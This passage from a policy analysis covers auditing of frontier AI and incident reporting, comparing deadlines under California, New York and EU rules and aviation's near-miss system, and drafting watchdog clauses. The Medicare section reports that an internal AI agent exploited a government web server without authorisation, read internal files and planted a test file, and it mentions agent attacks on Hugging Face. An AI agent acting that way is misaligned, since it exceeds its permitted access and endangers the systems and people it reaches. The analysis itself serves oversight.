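The combination of assigned auditors, fixed fees and repeat checks therefore has the strongest case, although auditing plants in Gujarat differs from auditing frontier AI. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the result with a numerical limit. An auditor's judgement that a safeguard is adequate is harder to check, but a second auditor could rerun a sample of the tests if the developer had kept the same version of the model and allowed access to it. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants to share among its auditors, whereas an AI auditor might expect to deal with the same few developers repeatedly.

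### Federal law and the states

Congress could override state laws on AI auditing. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that also deals with independent verification organisations, had not become law by early December 2026. Its effect on the states would depend on its preemption clause, the part of a federal statute that sets out which state laws it displaces. If the clause set a federal minimum, Illinois could keep its annual audit and California could add a licence. A clause that barred states from regulating frontier developers could cancel the Illinois audit, even if the federal scheme made verification voluntary. Rules on who may work as an auditor might survive such a clause because they regulate the auditor, not the developer.

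The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. These majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Some incoming committee leaders were also already lobbying against a special AI panel that might take over part of their work. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. If a federal law displaces the Illinois statute before January 2028, the country's first audit requirement for frontier AI will end before any audit is due.

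## Reporting channels for AI incidents

An Illinois auditor will examine a developer once a year, and an incident channel is meant to cover problems that arise between audits. Its rules must specify which events count, who must report them, and who receives the reports. They must also specify what starts the reporting period, how long the company then has to report, how people who speak up are protected, and what the public can read.

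These terms depend on one another. A 48-hour deadline is useless for an incident outside the definition, and a prompt report does little good if it goes to an inbox nobody monitors. Both problems came up in Australia in 2026.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

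The agent got the web server to carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company reviewed billions of past runs, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and began work on the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

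Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email, using the American date for the breach (18 June) and the Australian date for the email. The gap was just under 83 days in a single time zone, but 84 is the usual figure.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

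Of the 84 days, 55 passed before OpenAI is known to have documented the breach, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. A reporting deadline could have shortened the other 29 days. The Australian government was mostly responsible for the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office, and a named contact with a duty to pass on serious reports would have helped.

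### What different deadlines would have required

The table shows when a report would have been due under three deadlines. It uses the day Services Australia verified the vulnerability as the confirmation date, because OpenAI has not given a date for its own confirmation.

| Clock starts at | 48 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach (18 June) | 20 June | 21 June | 3 July |
| OpenAI's discovery (by 12 August) | 14 August | 15 August | 27 August |
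| Confirmation (15 September) | 17 September | 18 September | 30 September |

OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed every deadline in the first two rows and met every deadline in the third. If the deadline ran from discovery, the email would have been 27 days late under a 48-hour rule and 14 days late under a 15-day rule.

The deadline's starting point mattered more than its length. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours brings the due date forward by 13 days, while starting it at confirmation instead of discovery pushes the due date back by 34 days.

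A reporting deadline that runs from the event itself is hard to defend, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. If the deadline runs from confirmation, a company can delay it by investigating slowly. Discovery is a reasonable compromise, but it gives a developer little reason to look for incidents. FINRA's rule for brokers addresses this by counting from when the firm knew or should have known about the event. Under that wording, Australia could have argued that OpenAI should have detected an agent breaking into a government server well before August.

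"Discovery" can also be vague. An automated monitor might flag a strange run on Monday, an engineer might read the log on Thursday, and the company's lawyers might decide two weeks later that the run was an incident. California's law counts its reporting deadline from discovery but doesn't define "discover", so Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define it themselves.

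### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

California has required incident reports since 1 January 2026 under SB 53. The duty applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changes to them or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury
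- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, to get around the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

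The Medicare breach almost certainly fails this test. It injured nobody, and there is no sign of damage near that scale. The last item comes closest, but it covers deception of the developer. The agent got past the Australian website's defences, but no published evidence shows that it deceived OpenAI. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that supporters of stricter rules want a lower threshold so that companies have to report incidents like the recent hackings.

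New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, so the same breach in 2027 probably wouldn't count there either. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its reporting deadline is better. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it decides that one has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe so. If the facts were already plain, a company couldn't wait for its lawyers to reach a conclusion.

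Both laws let a developer amend its report later. A company can therefore send a short first report and add the details when it has them, which answers OpenAI's reason for waiting.

The European Union has a wider definition. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

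- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for the other kinds of serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories are also expected to provide an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

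| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Clock starts at | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement (code) |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" (Act); 2 to 15 days (code) |
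| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Public information | Yearly anonymised report from 2027 | Yearly anonymised report from 2028 | No duty to publish incident reports |

The five-day rule would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 17 August, but it is doubtful that the rule applied. The code lists cyberattacks among serious breaches, but the agent took no personal data, its target was outside Europe, and it was an internal agent, whereas the Act mainly concerns models on the European market. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, CNA reported. The Act would probably cover an attack on a European hospital, but the Medicare case suggests that its reach is less certain for attacks that cause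 no obvious harm.

California's and New York's laws also don't ensure that incident reports reach those affected. If California's law had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to tell a state office in Sacramento, but the law wouldn't have required anyone to tell Australia. California may pass reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities" as it sees fit. Neither law requires a developer to warn an organisation that the developer's model has attacked, even though that organisation needs to fix the vulnerability.

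California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million for failing to do so. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Who else can report

A developer that hides an incident has broken the law, but enforcement depends on someone finding out. California lets members of the public file reports, and the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a portal where they can do so confidentially. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it doesn't have to review those from the public.

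SB 53 also bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting concerns, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. These employees may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it a monthly update, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

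This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to find the Medicare breach in a log file might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law could still protect them. The list of permitted recipients also leaves out foreign governments and the press. New York's act has no comparable whistleblower section.

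### Proposals made in autumn 2026

The changes recommended in California's November report would fix the most obvious faults in SB 53. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the expert panel recommended a wider range of reportable incidents and a reporting deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. When Newsom ordered the work in September, he asked for the rules to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Had legislators already adopted that wording and still counted the deadline from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report to California by 14 August.

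The report would also require the Office of Emergency Services, after any emergency shutdown order, to investigate what went wrong and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News.

The other proposals are international, which suits incidents that cross borders, such as an American company's agent breaking into an Australian server. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body. It would set standards for containing AI models capable of hacking and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The scientists think the registry should eventually be public, and they argue that voluntary commitments from industry are not enough.

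Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. He may be right, but that is a weak argument against a registry, because other engineers can learn from those failures.

The Paris call, which France led in November, is less demanding, and companies have already signed it. Its signatories agreed to set up early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News. They also plan a public repository of non-sensitive information in a common format, but it would hold risk assessments, not incident reports. The companies also promised to shut down systems that go wrong, BetaKit reports.

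OpenAI signed the call, but Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed when it was announced. The two outlets give slightly different lists of countries, and neither includes Australia, so it's unclear whether OpenAI would now owe Australia a warning. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the call's contents but that it would "never work" without regulators to follow up. The Medicare case partly supports him, because OpenAI sent a warning voluntarily but nearly three months after the breach.

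The fourth proposal concerns near misses, failures that could have caused harm but did not. On 28 October the leaders of Norway and Finland hosted a virtual meeting of countries that had signed a statement calling for control of frontier models. The signatories included Australia but not the United States or China. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote afterwards that interested countries could begin with a pilot programme to test secure ways of sharing incident reports, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. He wanted the pilot to include serious failures and near misses "even if no actual harm has occurred". As Wong described it, the pilot was still under discussion and had no members, budget or start date.

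This proposal is the only one of the four aimed specifically at events that hurt nobody. The Medicare breach is arguably such an event, since the agent could have reached far more sensitive data than it did.

### How aviation gets people to report near misses

Wong took the idea from aviation, as did an earlier panel of experts in California. In June 2025, the panel recommended a system similar to those in aviation and healthcare, with compulsory incident reports from AI developers and voluntary ones from users (Mondaq, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*).

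The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

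The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run the programme instead. NASA had expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone. Its system opened in 1976 and works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report of something unsafe.
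2. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. If the hazard is urgent, they alert whoever can fix it.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter. It carries a date stamp and serves as proof of filing.
4. They add many of the anonymised reports to a public database and discuss some in a monthly newsletter.

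Reporters also get limited immunity. FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, unless the reports concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been accidental, must not show that the person is unfit to fly, and must be their first in five years.

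The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million since it opened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and misuse, recorded 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The two totals measure different things, so they can't be used to compare the risks of flying and AI. But a database of publicly known AI incidents will miss most of the near misses known only inside a company.

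Reporting to NASA is voluntary, and pilots who want immunity have an extra reason to file, so a rise in reports about one airport doesn't prove that the airport has become less safe. The reports help identify hazards but are a poor measure of how common they are.

### What AI could copy

The separate recipient for reports would be the easiest feature to carry over, but California doesn't have one. SB 53 doesn't bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it. The attorney general enforces the law and can pass on the reports. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents, so other developers may now be more reluctant to report anything they don't have to. The incident guidelines that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning could name an independent recipient.

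Confidentiality would be harder to achieve than in aviation, where NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a reader who knows the industry might identify the company from the type of model or the date. Within the company, a manager might work out which of six engineers had seen a particular log.

Limited immunity needs the most change to suit AI. It works for pilots because the FAA controls their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer, so they need protection from dismissal and from confidentiality agreements. Giving immunity to companies is riskier, because a developer could report every dubious experiment to protect itself from fines. Exclusions like those in the aviation rules, for deliberate violations, accidents and crimes, could limit this. The Medicare breach might then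 not qualify for immunity, if breaking into a government server counted as a crime.

Pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed, but AI developers may not know when their systems have had a near miss. OpenAI learned about the Medicare breach only by searching billions of old runs. A near-miss scheme for AI would therefore depend on developers checking their records, which a voluntary scheme can't require. This is a good reason to combine it with a compulsory duty to monitor internal agents. Aviation also combines voluntary and compulsory reporting, since airlines must report accidents to federal investigators.

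### Whether to publish the reports

California exempts incident reports from its public records law because, according to the legislature, they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". A report sent in August about the Medicare breach would have described how to break into a server that was still vulnerable, so secrecy was plainly right until Services Australia had fixed it.

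Publicity can also discourage reporting. A developer that expects headlines and lawsuits has a reason to interpret "critical safety incident" as narrowly as it can. In California it might prefer a fine of $1 million to the damage from a truthful report. The effect is probably stronger for near misses, since a company that isn't obliged to report them can stay quiet.

Both states address this by publishing only anonymised, combined information once a year. That protects companies well but may tell outsiders very little. SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly that California's first report could contain none, and readers wouldn't know whether developers had been careful or the hackings didn't qualify. If it contained two or three, the office might have to leave out most of the detail to keep the companies anonymous. Combined figures work better for near misses, because there could be hundreds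 of them.

Delayed publication looks more useful for serious incidents. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An AI channel could work similarly, with an immediate private warning to the victim and the authorities, and a public account once the victim has fixed the flaw or a deadline has passed. The deadline matters because some weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix, so waiting for one could delay publication indefinitely. The public account could leave out instructions that would help an attacker.

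Australia got a rough version of this. Albanese announced the breach 13 days after OpenAI's email, when repairs were already under way. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it first, which an agreed publication date would have prevented. The parliamentary documents followed in November. By then the incident had led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and had strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027, which it probably would not have done as a line in an anonymised annual total.

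## What the published terms would have to say

The effect of a reporting deadline depends heavily on which event it is counted from, and the effect of a watchdog's other terms also depends on their wording. An outsider can check a clause if two people with the same evidence would agree on whether a company had complied with it. For that, the clause usually has to name a company or person, a specific duty and a date.

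The terms would have to state what the standards require as well as when they are due. The White House accord's "minimum internal standards", which CNA reported, have a deadline but no stated content. Promises of outside testing can be even vaguer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the safety frameworks of the three companies behind the planned Standards Authority. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". A company that never hired an outside evaluator could claim to have kept any of these promises. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) likewise says its members carry out third-party assessments "where appropriate".

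### Minimum wording for ten provisions

The published terms would have to cover the eight features that an outsider needs to know about and, based on the earlier cases, how a body changes its standards and who reviews its work. The clauses below are invented, and a real body could choose other numbers.

| Provision | Question an outsider can't answer without it | Too vague to check | Clear enough to check |
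|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form and members | Whom does the body bind, and can they walk out? | "Leading developers may take part." | "This nonprofit's members are the companies in Annex A and their subsidiaries. A member may leave on 12 months' published notice." |
| Scope trigger | Does a developer's newest internal model count? | "The rules cover sufficiently advanced models." | "The rules cover any model above a threshold in Annex B, from the day a member first uses it in-house." |
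| Funding | Can a payer punish the body for a finding? | "Members will provide adequate resources." | "Each member pays the sum in Annex C by 31 January. A member that leaves gets no refund." |
| Board | Who can remove a director over an unpopular decision? | "The board will be balanced and independent." | "The outside panel in Annex D appoints six of the eleven directors. Only the panel can remove them, for a listed cause." |
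| Access | What could the body's staff not see? | "Evaluators will have appropriate access." | "Within five working days of a request, a member provides the models, records and staff interviews in Annex E, or written reasons for refusing." |
| Standards | Who can lower the bar, and would anyone notice? | "The body will review its standards regularly." | "The board publishes each draft for 30 days of comment, then votes in public. It reviews every standard within six months." |
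| Incident duties | Which failures will the body hear about? | "Members will promptly report serious incidents." | "A member reports any event in Annex F to the body within 72 hours of when it knew or should have known of it." |
| Sanctions and appeal | What happens to a developer that fails? | "The body may take suitable action." | "If a member doesn't fix a failure within 30 days, the body publishes it. An outside panel decides any appeal within a further 30 days." |
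| Publication | Has the body found anything? | "The body will share findings where appropriate." | "The body publishes the scope, result and limits of each assessment within 60 days." |
| Outside review | Who checks the watchdog's own work? | "The body welcomes independent scrutiny." | "Each year a reviewer whom no member chose repeats a tenth of the assessments and publishes the results." |

The annexes also have to be public, because a clause that refers to a secret list is no easier to check than one that promises "appropriate access". A clear clause can still be bad. For example, if each member promised to pay one dollar by 31 January, the promise would be easy to check, and readers would see at once that the body was weak.

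### Members, scope and the board

The text on legal form must name the organisation, list its members and set the conditions for joining and leaving. It should also cover subsidiaries, or a developer could move a project into a company that never signed. The legal form determines who can enforce a promise. If the watchdog is set up by a contract between developers, usually only the developers who signed it can sue.

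The scope clause needs to specify a measure, a threshold, who does the measuring and when the duties begin. If they begin at release, the clause doesn't cover models used only internally.

Choosing the measure is harder. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model or system as frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best. They admit this could miss a specialised model that scores poorly on general tests but is dangerous in one field. They also warn against relying on the computing power used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training for many models. Developers now get more of a model's ability from later training and from letting it compute for longer before it answers. One solution they mention is to set several thresholds and count a model as frontier if it meets any of them. The clause should also define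 which changes make an updated model count as a new one.

To assess the board, an outsider needs to know at least the number of seats, who fills each one, how long directors serve, which ties disqualify a candidate, and the grounds for removal. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's content decisions, offers a precedent on removal. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a separate trust holds the board members' contracts. The trustees must consent before anyone ends a contract, so Meta can't simply dismiss a member whose decision it dislikes.

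### Access to models, staff and records

Most outside evaluators have tested frontier models by sending prompts and reading the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on earlier research that found this access insufficient for many rigorous audits. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

Evaluators have learned more from inside a company. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several weaknesses the company didn't know about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

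Working on site doesn't guarantee access, though. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

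The most detailed work on how deep an audit should go comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank whose staff led the paper by Brundage and colleagues. Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

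The paper proposes four levels of assurance, with very rough estimates of what they would cost:

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely what the company says and provides | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 per audit |
| 2 | Mainly direct evidence, gathered over months | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more per audit |
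| 3 | Full access and monitoring over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Monitoring designed to catch a determined, well-funded cheat | Completely new ways of evading it | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible. A developer that has passed a level 1 audit and one that has passed a level 3 audit could both call themselves "independently audited", so an access clause should state the level.

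The clause must also list what evaluators can see. The list should include versions of models without safeguards, which show what could happen if the safeguards failed. Useful records include incident reports, internal risk assessments and logs of safety decisions. For staff, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If evaluators ask for more, the developer must provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

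Some refusals will be legitimate, because privacy law or export controls can limit what a company shares. Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator record a plan before testing starts that states the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence needed. A company that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding records.

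Brundage and colleagues would go further when a company refuses without adequate justification. They want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have counted against the company. The two rules are compatible, since "insufficient evidence" applies to justified refusals and the adverse inference to unjustified ones. Financial auditors already have standards for both situations.

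### Who may work as an auditor

Access is worth less if the auditor depends on the developer, so the terms should state how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields use limits of 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. They doubt that those limits suit frontier AI, which has so few possible clients, though an auditor could reduce its dependence by working for other kinds of company.

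Auditors' personal ties to the companies are also a problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI's safety, and many other experts own shares in the companies they would have to assess. Banning everyone with shares could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, the paper would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the audited company and require others on the team to disclose theirs. Someone who recently left the company could do a narrow technical job on the audit but not lead it. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling advice to companies they assess, much as American law restricts what financial auditors may sell to their clients.

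### A funding example with three members

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, together give a watchdog $100 million a year. The Information reported a plan with three members, but the sums here are invented. The developers could pay equal shares, or A could pay $50 million, B $30 million and C $20 million.

| | Equal payments | Payments of 50, 30 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single payment | $33.3 million | $50 million |
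| Budget left if that payer leaves | $66.7 million | $50 million |
| Increase the other two need to fill the gap | 50% | 100% |
| Time a $75 million reserve would fill the gap | 27 months | 18 months |

With unequal payments, A's departure would halve the budget. B would have to pay $60 million and C $40 million to restore it, but they might prefer a smaller watchdog. The directors and staff would know this even if A never threatened to leave.

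Equal payments reduce the largest loss to a third of the budget, but a fourth member would owe $25 million however small it was, which would strengthen Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel. The International Accord, a safety agreement between clothing brands, uses a sliding scale of fees, which makes it easier for small firms to join but gives the largest payers more leverage. Even with equal payments, a watchdog would need at least seven members for each to supply less than 15 percent of its income.

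**Notice period.** If A must give 12 months' notice and keep paying, the watchdog receives another $50 million after A decides to leave, and can publish the disputed finding while A is still a member. The notice period delays the loss of A's funding but doesn't prevent it, so a director planning two years ahead still has a reason to keep A happy. The clause must also keep A's other duties in force, or A could keep paying but stop giving evaluators access.

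**Reserve.** A reserve of $75 million would replace A's payments for 18 months. With a year's notice as well, the body would have two and a half years at full budget to find new members or shrink gradually. A 10 percent surcharge on the members' payments would take seven and a half years to raise that much, so the founders would have to pay in most of it at the start. They would also have to give up any right to a refund. If A could take back half the reserve when it left, the remaining $37.5 million would replace its payments for only nine months.

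**Compulsory levy.** A statute could require every frontier developer to pay, which three companies can't do by contract. A would then still owe $50 million a year if it left the watchdog, so its departure wouldn't reduce the watchdog's funding. A could still lobby whoever set the rate, but only through a process that other companies and the public could follow.

Kalkar and colleagues favour a compulsory fund. An administrator that neither developers nor evaluators controlled would collect the fees and assign the evaluators. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the payers nor the original evaluators could veto that work. The closest precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The law requires listed companies and brokers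 to pay its fees. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations in AI evaluation and could benefit from such a fund, but random assignment and pooled fees helped make auditors in Gujarat more honest.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. Besides levies, they mention payment by insurers, since an insurer loses money if an auditor underestimates a risk.

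Without a statute, the closest developers could come to a levy is to pay several years' funding into an irrevocable trust. Meta initially put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, to last six years. The board still depends on Meta to add more, so a trust like this only gives a watchdog years of notice before it loses its funding. The funding clause should also cover computing credits, because a developer can withdraw them as easily as cash.

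### Standards, incidents and sanctions

The published terms must state who can propose a change to a standard, how long the public has to comment, what majority the board needs to approve it and how often the board reviews each standard. Lowering a standard should be harder than raising one. Requiring a larger majority and published reasons for lowering one would be enough to draw attention to a change that mainly helped members.

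At a minimum, the terms on incident reporting would have to state which events must be reported, to whom, within what time, and when that time starts. The events should include escapes from a test environment, even if they hurt nobody.

A sanctions clause has to connect a particular failure to a particular consequence. Charnock and colleagues suggest steps that a voluntary body could adopt without any legal power:

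1. The developer makes a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the evaluators' findings.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. The developer publishes which recommendations it will adopt and how, and periodically reports its progress.

They expect the most serious unresolved concerns to go to a government body as embedded assessments mature. The terms could go further by requiring these concerns to be published automatically if the developer missed a deadline. Competitors then wouldn't have to vote on punishing one another, which should reduce the antitrust risk.

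The appeal clause needs to name who decides appeals, set a deadline for the decision and state whether a sanction applies while an appeal is pending. An appeal as slow as Eric Smith's against FINRA could still be undecided when the model it concerned is no longer in use. The clause could suspend a fine during an appeal but keep an order to fix a dangerously faulty safeguard in force.

### Public rules and confidential findings

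Rules almost never need to be secret. Knowing who sits on the board, or how many days a developer has to hand over a log, won't help anybody attack a computer or build a weapon. FINRA and INPO both publish most of their rules. Findings may need to be secret, because a report on an AI model could describe how to misuse it.

| Always public | Confidential until a fix or a set date | Confidential for longer |
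|---|---|---|
| Charter, members and each member's payments | Weaknesses that a developer hasn't fixed | Test questions and answers still in use |
| Directors, auditors and their ties to developers | Details of an incident that would help another attacker | Instructions for an attack or a weapon |
| Standards, scope thresholds and access rights | Draft findings the developer hasn't yet answered | Model weights and training methods |
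| Incident definitions, sanctions and appeal rules | Plans for unreleased products | Names of people who reported problems |

A developer may try to keep an embarrassing finding from being published by calling it sensitive. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed. The terms must therefore specify who writes the public version.

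The proposals differ on who should publish the findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether a removal affected the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues' approach is safer because it gives the developer less chance to soften a bad result. It also has a partial precedent, since METR once read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

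Someone with power over the developer must be able to read the full version, as the NRC could with INPO's reports. Kalkar and colleagues would send it to the body that licenses evaluators and, where a company needs to correct something, to the relevant regulator or court. The public would get a statement of each evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. The watchdog could also publish how many findings it was withholding and when it would next review each one, so that secrecy would not become permanent by default.

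### Who reviews the watchdog

The clause on outside review must state who picks the reviewer, how often reviews take place and whether the reviewer can repeat the watchdog's tests. The ability to repeat tests matters most, because a reviewer who only reads the watchdog's reports cannot check the results in them.

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to "audit the auditors", and suggest that a second auditor with the same access could redo an audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose checking some evaluations at random, along with those that had major consequences or drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and could lose its licence after repeated failures. No such reviewer exists for frontier AI yet, so a new watchdog could meanwhile ask a university or a foreign government's testing institute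 to review its work, if it gave them enough access.

### Would early rules lock in poor tests?

Tests of frontier AI are still immature, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that an international network of such institutes has completed its first guidance on best practice. When members met in Seoul, they still had open questions about how to evaluate AI agents. Brundage and colleagues warn that standards traditionally change over years while AI capabilities change within months. A detailed rulebook written in December 2026 could therefore require everyone to keep running a test even after every new model passes it.

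That is a good argument against writing tests into a charter but a poor one against publishing the charter, because most of the ten provisions don't contain any tests. A 12-month notice period or a rule on removing directors will work equally well for the next generation of models.

The tests and thresholds can go in an annex with an expiry date. For example, a test could lapse after six months unless the board renewed it and published evidence that it still distinguished dangerous models from safe ones. Kalkar and colleagues would separate the criteria that evaluators can already measure reliably from those they can't, and add duties as methods improve. The evaluator would have to disclose when no reliable method existed for a question. Brundage and colleagues would let a certificate lapse when a developer changed the model or safeguards it covered.

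Frequent revision would give developers more chances to argue for easier tests. Brundage and colleagues note that overly flexible standards encourage companies to shop for a favourable opinion. But revising too rarely is most dangerous for the scope trigger, because an outdated threshold could exempt a dangerous model altogether. A short review period and a second threshold would reduce that risk, but someone would still have to notice in time that the threshold was outdated.

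### Would companies comply only on paper?

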